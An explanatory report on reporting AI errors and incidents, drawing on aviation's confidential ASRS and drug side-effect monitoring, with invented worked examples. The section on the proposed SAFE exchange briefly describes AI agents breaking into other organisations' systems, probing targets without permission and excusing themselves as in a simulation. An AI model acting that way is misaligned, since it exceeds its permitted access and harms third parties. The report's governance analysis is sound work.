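# Error records for AI systems: proposals, precedents and practical limits

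## What an error record is and who might have to keep it

An error record for an AI system is an account of something the system did wrong, kept where someone can consult it later. It may be a file that software writes while the system runs, a form that a company sends to a regulator, or an entry in a public database. Error records have long existed in nuclear power, aviation and medicine, but they are new for AI. The European Union, China, California and New York have passed reporting rules, but researchers still disagree about what the reports are for.

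In an invented example, a small accounting firm asks an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps) to delete duplicate invoices from last year. The agent takes "last year" to mean the past twelve months and deletes several hundred originals as well. This is an error because the action departs from what the developer or user intended, whether or not it does harm. If the firm restores the files from a backup within the hour, the event is a near miss, meaning it could have done harm but did not. If there is no backup and a client misses a tax deadline, the event is an incident, because an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The log is the record the software made while the agent worked, including the instruction, each command and the time of each. An incident report is an account written afterwards and sent to someone outside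 the team that runs the system. The accounting firm, as the deployer, might send one to the agent's developer or to a public authority.

Definitions of an AI incident vary, and laws and public databases each have their own wording. The OECD's definition, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), requires actual harm. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) includes behaviour that could cause harm, so the restored invoices count as an incident under its definition but not under the OECD's.

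### Four separate duties

A demand that AI systems "record their errors" can mean any of four obligations, and a law can impose one without the others.

A duty to log requires the developer to build recording into the system and the deployer to store the records, so that a list of the invoices a system deleted, for example, is still available later. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, asked for common standards for such audit trails, since outside auditors depend on what the developer has documented. A company can still keep a log for years without any outsider seeing it, and there are reasons to keep it private, because the log may contain whatever users typed. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that attackers can recover sensitive information even after a firm has pseudonymised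 its data.

A duty to report to an authority falls on the firm and concerns selected events. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to tell market surveillance authorities, the bodies that enforce product rules, about serious incidents. It does not oblige them to tell the public, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?*

Public access therefore needs its own rule. In a report on AI accountability, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration says that individuals and communities would need a practical way to file reports and use those filed by others (*AI Output Disclosures*, 2024). The case for publication rests partly on precedent. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mining, where injuries became less common after companies had to include their safety records in filings for investors. They also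 cite a study in which AI providers reduced the error gaps in their systems after an outside audit published them.

The remaining duty is to show buyers and users the history of the particular system on offer. The accounting firm, when choosing an agent, would want to know whether this version has deleted the wrong files before, how often relative to its use, and whether the developer has fixed the fault. It would learn little of this from a public entry about one event at another company. Proposals tend to overlook buyers and users. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers document every safety incident, its causes and the response to it, but the recipients it lists are governments, other developers and independent experts. US securities law requires listed companies to describe their material risks in public, but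 it defines "material" by what a reasonable investor would consider important, which may differ from what matters to a customer.

These duties do not always occur together in practice, and at least one assessment scores several of their elements separately. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has one criterion for an official reporting channel and another for a legal obligation to use it, and a government could meet both without publishing anything. Further criteria cover whether near misses count, whether there are formal arrangements for passing information between institutions or notifying the public, and whether official records of specific incidents have appeared since 2024.

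### From event to lesson

Several things have to happen before an error at one firm prevents an error at another, and some events drop out at each step. The software logs the event, and a person or a monitoring program detects it. Someone decides that it is reportable, and someone files the report. An analyst then works out the cause, and a developer or deployer changes something.

The table follows 1,000 errors as far as a register. All its figures are invented.

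| Stage | Share that passes | Starting case | Perfect filing | Detection doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Logged | 90% | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Detected | 20% | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| Judged reportable | 50% | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Reported | 80% | 72 | 90 | 144 |

Multiplying the shares gives 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 72 filed cases. A law that made firms file every case they had judged reportable would raise the total to 90. Doubling the detection rate to 40% without improving filing would raise it to 144. Detection has more room to improve because it could in principle rise fivefold from 20%, while filing can rise only by a quarter from 80%.

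An inspection can make underreporting (the share of reportable events for which no report exists) look lower than it is. In the same example, an inspector who checks the firm's own list of 90 reportable cases finds 18 without a report, which suggests that underreporting is 20%. But if half of all 1,000 errors, including those nobody noticed, were reportable, then 428 of the 500 reportable errors would have no report, or about 86%.

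Real events pass through the stages at varying rates. A deleted client folder is easier to notice than a slightly wrong figure in a spreadsheet, so a register will over-represent conspicuous failures. Detection also doesn't always begin with a log. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. That percentage covers only detected incidents, and the number that went undetected is unknown.

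Developers run several layers of automated detection. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers that cost more to run examine the interactions flagged by the fast ones, and periodic reviews search the accumulated logs. People have to check the alerts from every layer, which becomes a bottleneck as use grows. Some evidence is also out of the developer's reach because it is held by cloud providers, companies that build the model into their own products, or the people affected, such as someone whose invoices have disappeared.

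A firm has more leeway in deciding what is reportable than in filing the report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe a study by Kesari of US state laws on data breaches. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

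An analyst needs more than a filed report to explain why an agent failed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the causes of such failures into three groups, and the invoice case may involve all three. The misreading of "last year" is a cognitive error, the cause closest to the event. Contextual factors, such as permission to delete anything on the shared drive without asking, and system factors, meaning choices the developer made in design and training, may also have contributed. An analyst can guess at the misreading from the deployer's summary alone, but needs the log and details of the system to establish the other causes. A reporting duty without a logging duty may therefore produce many reports that teach little about why agents fail.

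### Why firms may disclose too little

After a failure, a firm decides whether to learn from it and, separately, whether to tell anyone else. The standard argument for compulsory disclosure concerns the second decision. Brundage and colleagues observed that an organisation that shares an incident bears the harms, such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from the account benefits. Avin and colleagues called this a classic collective action problem, made worse when a firm cannot trust its competitors to be equally frank.

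In another example with invented numbers, ten firms each have one failure to describe. A firm that publishes a frank account loses 5 units of reputation, and the account is worth 1 unit to each of the other nine. If all ten publish, each loses 5 units and gains 9, for a net gain of 4. A firm that stays silent while the others publish gains 9 and loses nothing. Each firm does better by staying silent whatever the others do, but if all ten stay silent, each ends up with zero instead of 4.

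The reply is that firms already have strong reasons to take failures seriously. Customers leave products that lose their files, injured parties sue, and a reputation for carelessness is expensive. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists market forces, regulation and liability among the mechanisms that shape companies' incentives to develop AI responsibly, but also argues that a collective action problem may remain. The reply is persuasive about the first decision, since a developer whose agent deletes invoices will probably repair it. It is weaker on the second, because a competitor's customers gain nothing from a repair that the competitor never hears about.

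Allmendinger and colleagues tested the related claim that harms to other people eventually cost a company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue, so the company discloses them to investors as risks. They matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings that the companies involved made before and after each one. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include malfunctions, false outputs and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The share of incidents with no such disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The claim therefore has some support where a failure threatens the company directly, but very little where the harm is spread across so many people that nobody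 can sue.

Even the better-covered failures rarely led to an account that other firms could learn from. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. This low share may not reflect concealment, because a single incident at a company of Alphabet's size may not matter to investors, and the study could not observe what companies repaired internally. The study also excluded privately held developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

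Liability gives a company a reason to prevent failures, but also a reason to keep quiet about those that have already happened. Wei and Heim report that individuals and companies commonly name fear of liability as a reason for not reporting, and that some firms deliberately keep less documentation in case it is used in court. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if the law shielded those reports from use in litigation.

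One solution is to require firms to disclose. Avin and colleagues suggested that, until regulation arrives, firms could disclose anonymously to a trusted third party, which makes disclosure less damaging to them. Kolt and colleagues would instead share safety information only with developers that contribute some. In the ten-firm example, a silent firm would then give up 9 units to save 5, so publishing would be the better choice. However, a firm might submit trivial reports just to gain access.

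### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Anyone designing a scheme for collecting reports has to decide who reports what to whom, and what happens next. Wei and Heim, who were interested in general-purpose AI such as large language models, identified seven such choices after comparing reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

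1. The policy goal is either to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable for them. Few systems manage both, because the prospect of a fine discourages the candour that learning needs.
2. The designer chooses who submits reports and who receives them. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider and only 10% a government agency, so a scheme that listens only at the government's door will miss most complaints.
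3. Reports may concern safety, rights or security. Most existing systems do not take both safety and rights cases, although one AI failure can involve both.
4. The threshold may sit at actual harm, at near misses, or earlier still, at a dangerous capability or a system already in use in a setting where it could do damage. By one estimate from healthcare, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.
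5. Reporting may be voluntary or mandatory. Mandates generally cover severe harm, and voluntary channels pick up the near misses and minor faults that a mandate leaves out.
6. The reporter's identity may be open to everyone who sees the report, confidential to a few trusted people, or unknown even to the recipient. Full anonymity protects the reporter and makes a follow-up investigation difficult or impossible.
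7. The recipient may share the information with selected parties, publish it, investigate, or take regulatory action.

A choice on one point limits the others. A scheme that relies on volunteers to report errors for learning can hardly send their reports straight to a body that fines them, so Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both learning and accountability may need separate systems. Proposals for AI have seldom addressed every point. Of 30 academic and policy articles they examined, 21 did not discuss the reporter's anonymity, 18 did not specify whether reporting would be compulsory, and 14 did not describe what would follow a report. Only three covered all seven points. Wei and Heim did not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits, and they acknowledge that other governance practices might achieve learning or accountability better than incident reporting.

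## Confidential reporting in aviation

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to NASA, and if they meet certain conditions, the aviation regulator will not fine them or suspend their licences. This arrangement, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), has run for fifty years, and at least two proposals for AI incident reporting use it as a model.

Confidential reporting in aviation began with the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years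 of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that punishes them. NASA cannot penalise pilots. It opened the system, which the FAA funds, on 15 April 1976. By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports, and more than 10,000 now arrive in a typical month.

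### From report to alert

Anyone who works in aviation may file a report. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026. Private and other non-airline pilots sent 16%, flight attendants 15% and air traffic controllers 3%.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* A controller told him to stay out of a block of controlled airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction, and he believed he had permission to enter. He flew through a corner of the airspace without incident and reported himself.

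A report consists of a narrative and an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA does not remove the names from these reports before sending them.

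Every other report stays confidential. An analyst may call the reporter to clear up a detail. NASA then returns the identification strip with a date stamp, as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or the people named in the narrative, and they combine reports of the same event into one record. They code the most useful records with a standard vocabulary and publish them in a searchable database. Finally, they destroy the originals. The FAA wrote in 2021 that no breach of confidentiality had occurred under NASA's management.

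Only some reports go through all of these steps. When InvestigateWest, a news organisation, looked at the system some years ago, about ten part-time experts were reading every report but fully processing only 20%, and the budget had not grown since 1997. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not check whether reports are true.

When a report points to a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart or a faulty navigation aid, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It sends Alert Bulletins about urgent hazards and For Your Information notices about lesser ones, and raises some of both in a monthly teleconference with the FAA. It has issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on them, though recipients often reply. In the system's first quarter, the FAA and others responded to 108 of 130 bulletins, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting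 system*. After a notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a stretch of closed pavement for a taxiway.

NASA also says the reports considerably influenced the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. It concedes that nobody can count the accidents such changes prevented.

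### What the pilot gets in return

The reporter has two separate protections. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may still learn of the same event from another source, such as a controller who watched the aircraft stray. In that case it can investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

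- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal that the pilot lacked the necessary competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the last condition was met. The waiver is a policy set out in a circular that does not have the force of law, so it binds the FAA less firmly than the ban on using reports does.

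The public gives up little in this bargain. The FAA waives penalties for honest mistakes that harmed nobody, but keeps its full powers to act on recklessness and anything that ended in an accident. Confidentiality alone would make reporting safer but not worth the trouble. The waiver gives pilots a reason to report, because they lose it if they stay silent and the FAA finds out anyway.

### Accident investigations and flight data

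ASRS collects only what people noticed and chose to report. NTSB investigators work on accidents whether or not anyone volunteers information, and they can examine a single event in much more detail. They study wreckage and flight recorders, reconstruct the flight in simulators and question witnesses at public hearings. But they usually arrive after people have died, and they see few of the near misses that preceded the accident.

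Airlines and the FAA also collect data from equipment. Many airlines download recordings from their aircraft and search them for signs of trouble, and the FAA stores radar tracks. These data capture events that the crew missed or preferred not to mention. Because the data cover nearly all flights in an area, analysts can also use them to calculate how often such events occur. But the data seldom show why an event happened. Radar can show that two aircraft came close, but not whether the pilots could see each other and were keeping apart on purpose. Pilots and controllers can supply that context, for instance that the radio was too busy for a warning. A later section examines a similar gap in the recorders built into AI systems.

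### Why report counts are not rates

The number of ASRS reports depends on how often things go wrong, how much people fly and how willing they are to report problems. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The 39% drop in 2020 does not mean that flying became 39% safer, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported that NASA described the later rise as a sign of a healthy safety culture. That may be right, but the count would also have risen if more had gone wrong.

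The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a similar programme for business aviation, faced the opposite problem in 2025, when the number of reports fell. According to the trade publication AIN (2025), the foundation said safety may have improved but cautioned that fewer people might be taking part. In a review a year later, ACSF (2026) concluded that voluntary reports help to locate risk but cannot yet be used to measure how much that risk has changed.

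Reports and measurements of close calls can differ widely, as they did around Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines passenger jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Investigators then searched existing records for earlier close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters in the area. The table gives their counts from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), with annual averages.

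| Record | Period | Events | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS database | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports to an FAA programme | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airline programmes | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Evasive commands from airliners' collision-avoidance systems | 2021–2024 | 78 | 19.5 |
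| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 26 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |

The radar counts come from analysts at ASIAS, a programme that pools data from the FAA, airlines and other operators. The counts covered 944,179 commercial flights into and out of the airport, so the 15,214 encounters amount to 1.6% of operations. Most of those encounters were probably not near-collisions, because pilots near Reagan routinely kept apart by sight. The 85 closest encounters are a better comparison with reports in the ASRS database. On annual averages, there were nearly thirty such encounters per report. That ratio is rough because the periods differ, the categories do not match exactly, and the database leaves out reports that its analysts did not select for full processing.

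Controllers had to report certain losses of separation, but these reports recorded fewer close calls per year than airline pilots' voluntary reports. A former employee of the control tower told investigators that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad".

### Records that nobody acted on

The few ASRS reports were still informative. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, a pilot described getting a collision warning on approach to Reagan National Airport. A helicopter was about 300 feet below, and the controller had said nothing about it. The pilot asked for better separation between landing aircraft and the helicopters that fly along the river.

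Several organisations could have identified the danger, but each had only part of the data or did not look. The FAA's air traffic branch had access to almost all of the data and still missed the risk, as its officials acknowledged at a hearing. One of its computer programs flagged 874 risky encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them mainly for rule violations and classified none as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. Radar data also showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights along the part of the route where the collision happened had exceeded the permitted altitude at least once. The FAA had not been tracking this before the accident.

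PSA Airlines reviewed its pilots' reports and the warnings from its collision-avoidance systems, but those systems give no evasive commands below 900 feet, so the airline had almost no information about the most dangerous stretch near the runway. It also had no access to the radar-based measurements. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no near-miss reports from the area. Other helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out.

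Staff at the Reagan tower had used reports to identify a hotspot where the collision later occurred. They proposed changes to the helicopter charts but met resistance higher up in the FAA. The NTSB counts the agency's failures to review available data and to act on recommendations among the probable causes of the accident. It has since recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in one.

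NASA can send an alert, but it cannot move a helicopter route. A reporting system for AI therefore needs someone with both the duty and the power to act on a pattern.

### Two proposals for AI

Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, published in January 2025 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops standards and does not regulate companies, would take NASA's role. Developers, researchers, whistleblowers and people harmed by AI could file reports. The hub would accept reports of hazards as well as actual harms, from discriminatory tenant screening to help with building weapons. People filing reports would have to fill in as little as possible and could choose to give their names only to the hub's staff.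 Robusto wants Congress to guarantee this confidentiality by law because, in his view, databases without such a guarantee mostly collect cases that the media have already covered.

His plan includes no waiver of penalties, so a developer would risk less by reporting to the hub than by publishing, but would gain little from either. As in the earlier ten-firm example, a firm would still do better to stay silent if a frank report harmed it at all.

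The second proposal came from industry. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for security incidents involving AI agents. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a model. Members would report any case where an AI system enters another organisation's computers without authorisation or breaches confidential information. They would also report certain near misses, and any agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission.

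Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out most of the timetable. Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. Customers exposed to the incident would hear about it within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A member could not use its agent's belief that it was in a simulation as an excuse. SAFE would look for failures recurring across companies and recommend controls, and it might also publish reusable tests and detection rules.

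In some respects SAFE resembles an accident investigation more than ASRS. A break-in at another company has already harmed someone, and ASRS offers neither confidentiality nor a waiver for accidents. NASA destroys the original ASRS reports, while SAFE members would have to preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the software through which an agent acts would serve as its flight recorder. Such records would help analysts find causes, but they would also be detailed evidence against the member that keeps them.

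SAFE offers no legal protection in exchange. Under the draft, regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights, and TinyFish, an AI company, points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the preserved records in court. Nvidia's Julien Soriano replied that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. The alliance is relying on cybersecurity firms' existing habit of sharing information about threats. But those firms mostly share information about attacks by outsiders, whereas a SAFE report would describe a member's own system attacking someone else. Support for the draft is also weak evidence that companies will file incident reports once their lawyers have read them.

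Short of full immunity, authorities could promise not to use the report itself against the company while remaining free to act on what they learn from other sources. The FAA does this, and Australia has a similar limited-use rule. Such a promise would not stop private lawsuits unless the law also kept the report out of court.

Accascina raises a different objection in CircleID, arguing that pilots trust ASRS partly because a public body with no commercial interest in the outcome holds the reports. SAFE would instead be built around its participants, with governments as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation answers that no single vendor or industry segment would control the findings. Accascina would keep the reports confidential but make the lessons public by default, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the company concerned could review. NASA already works this way,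 and its free monthly newsletter of lessons from reports gets over 1.5 million reads a year.

### Pilots, firms and employees

ASRS is hard to copy for AI systems mainly because pilots report as individuals. The pilot made the mistake, remembers it and has a licence to lose, so a promise not to suspend that licence is a strong incentive to report. An AI agent has no licence, and the evidence of its mistake is usually in a company's logs. The company fears lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity more than the suspension of a permit, and a regulator can waive only its own penalties.

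The conditions of the waiver also fit companies badly. A pilot may well go five years without a finding against them, but a developer whose agents carry out huge numbers of tasks could use up its one exemption quickly and would then have no more reason to report than before. Removing names would also protect companies less than pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and the technical details of an incident could reveal which one was responsible.

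Justin Flores, a reader, commented under Accascina's article that a waiver for a large AI company would be harder to justify politically than one for a private pilot. He added that pilots have good reason to admit going off course because controllers can see it without a report, whereas the public learns of an AI incident only when the provider discloses it. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists.

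AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes a separate FAA programme that offers leniency to airlines and other certified businesses that disclose their own violations before inspectors discover them. These disclosures go straight to the regulator, and the programme depends on inspectors who might otherwise find the violations themselves. An AI authority would need comparable access to companies' systems before it could offer the same leniency.

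Another answer is to let employees file reports, as pilots do. The engineers and testers who read an agent's transcripts often know what happened, and they have less to lose from a report than their employer does. Robusto would accept their reports and protect them from retaliation by current or former employers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends both whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting, but as separate measures.

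An employee could tell the hub about an incident that the company had decided to keep quiet. No promise to the company can ensure that such an incident is reported. Pilots report their own errors and need protection from the regulator, whereas an AI engineer usually reports on the employer's product and needs protection from the employer. Removing the engineer's name would do little to hide who made the report if only four people had investigated the incident. A pilot can tell an analyst most of the story from memory over the phone, but an engineer may have no right to hand over the logs needed to explain what the agent did.

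A closer precedent is the Aviation Safety Action Program at US airlines, the source of the 85 pilot reports near Reagan. Employees report to their own company's program, and a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials reviews each case. Once the committee accepts a report, nobody can use it as grounds for discipline. The company may also send a copy to NASA. An AI developer could set up a similar committee with an outside body such as NIST, as long as someone independent of management took the union's place. Legal protection would not be enough if managers treated reports as disloyalty. The former Reagan tower employee said that she had repeatedly raised safety concerns, suffered retaliation and eventually moved to another FAA job.

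## Side-effect reports for medicines and medical devices

Drug regulators rely on reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers to monitor medicines after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Unlike pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA, a doctor who reports a side effect is usually describing somebody else's product. *Adverse drug reaction reporting and monitoring* traces the growth of pharmacovigilance to the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative taken by pregnant women caused severe birth defects. In the United States, a similar system already covers medical devices that contain AI, and some researchers want to copy it for AI in general.

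The World Health Organization defines an adverse drug reaction as a harmful and unintended response to a drug at the doses people normally take. The European Medicines Agency's definition also covers abnormal doses, including those taken in abuse and addiction.

Clinical trials miss many side effects because too few people take part. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 patients. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9999^3,000 ≈ 0.26), and raising that chance to 95% would require about 30,000 people. A single case would be weak evidence that the drug was responsible, since livers also fail for other reasons. Trials also tend to be short, and many exclude pregnant women and people who take several other medicines.

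Reports from everyday practice can fill this gap when a harm is rare and striking, but they work less well when a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common. *Reporting, Monitoring, and Handling of Adverse Drug Reactions in Australia* recounts that the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) raised the risk of heart attacks and that millions of people had taken it before it left the market. A doctor who sees one more heart attack in an elderly patient has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

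### Who reports to whom

In the United States, drug manufacturers must report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors, other health workers and patients can choose whether to report them. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces this arrangement to two laws. Congress passed the first in 1938, after more than 100 people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety. That law required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Amendments in 1962 required them to report adverse reactions to drugs already on sale.

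A patient or doctor can report a side effect directly to the FDA through its MedWatch programme or tell the manufacturer, which then has to pass the information on. The manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious reaction that the label does not mention. Health workers who report voluntarily have some protection from civil liability.

The United Kingdom has run its Yellow Card scheme since 1964. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency now receives the reports, mostly online. As in the United States, companies are legally required to report, while health workers and the public can report voluntarily. Both countries accept reports based on suspicion alone.

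A report can be very short. The Swiss regulator, for example, accepts one that identifies a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction.

### How many reactions go unreported

To measure underreporting, researchers need a second, more thorough count of the same reactions. They may search hospital records or send questionnaires to the doctors of everyone who received a new drug. They then check how many of the reactions they find had reached the regulator.

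*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 studies of under-reporting from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in the five general practice studies that looked at them separately and 95% in five hospital studies. Another 19 studies each followed a specific severe reaction to a specific drug, and their median was 85%.

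That spread makes it hard to correct the official figures. Sixty reports would represent about 330 reactions if 82% go unreported, but 3,000 if 98% do. The true numbers may be higher, because even a thorough search misses some cases.

Later research shows that reporting rates vary widely with the reaction and the place. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. The national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years. In an Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of the severe skin reactions in a group of 81 patients.

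A legal duty to report does not by itself prevent underreporting. Swiss health professionals must report serious reactions, yet earlier studies found that they had reported only 3% to 12% of those that sent patients to hospital. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, searched for the cases instead. They used the diagnosis codes that hospitals already record to pick out likely drug reactions among about 23,500 admissions to four hospitals in the second half of 2023. They then read 814 patient files and stopped, as planned, when they had confirmed 200 cases. The four hospitals had previously sent the regulator an average of 18 reports a year. Weber and colleagues estimate that a full year of searching would produce roughly 500.

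The median time was one minute to screen a file and eight minutes to prepare a report. Part of the increase depends on the definition used. Of the 200 cases, 56 were acute poisonings, and a definition limited to normal doses would exclude most of them. Even without the poisonings, the search found far more cases than the hospitals had reported in any recent year. An AI developer could search its logs in a similar way if they contain something as informative as a diagnosis code.

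Doctors may also fail to report because they never suspect the drug. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* (2022) describes a survey in which 50 of 132 health professionals admitted they had not always reported suspected reactions. Among the 55 who had never filed a report, 43 said they would have done so if they had noticed a reaction. Some of them had probably treated a patient with a reaction and not recognized it. Reminding such people of their duty to report would not help much, because they do not think they have anything to report.

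### Finding a signal without knowing how many people take the drug

The FDA receives about six million reports a year on all the products it regulates. It cannot investigate each one, so analysts search for reactions that are reported unusually often with a particular product. One simple measure, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a given reaction with the same share of reports for all other drugs. The example below uses invented numbers.

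| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 180 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 9,900 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/200) / (100/10,000) = 0.10/0.01 = 10

Liver failure appears in 20 of the 200 reports on drug X (10%) and in 1% of the reports on other drugs. If drug X were like the other drugs, about 2 of its reports would mention liver failure.

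Analysts usually set further conditions to avoid mistaking coincidences for signals. González Mariño (2026), in *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, counted a result as a signal only if the PRR was at least 2, there were at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the usual 5% significance level. Drug X's value is about 129, well above that threshold.

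The PRR partly avoids the problem of underreporting. If doctors report only one in twenty reactions to drug X, whatever the reaction, both a and b shrink by the same factor and the ratio does not change. But the PRR becomes misleading when people become more willing to report one reaction than another. Suppose a newspaper links drug X to liver failure and doctors start reporting twice as many of the liver failure cases they see in patients taking it. Then a rises from 20 to 40, and the PRR becomes (40/220)/0.01 = 18.2, even though the drug is no more dangerous than before. Duplicate reports of the same 20 patients would have the same effect.

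Publicity appears to have influenced reporting after COVID-19 vaccination. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2026) used health records from Spain's Valencia region to find cases of this rare nerve disorder after vaccination. Doctors had reported only about 28% of them as suspected reactions. The share was much higher for the viral vector vaccines, which had been in the news because of blood clots, than for the mRNA vaccines. The study suggests that the extra attention explains the difference, though it notes that the product information for the vector vaccines already listed the disorder. It cites another study in which reporting of the disorder ranged from 12% to 64% depending on the vaccine.

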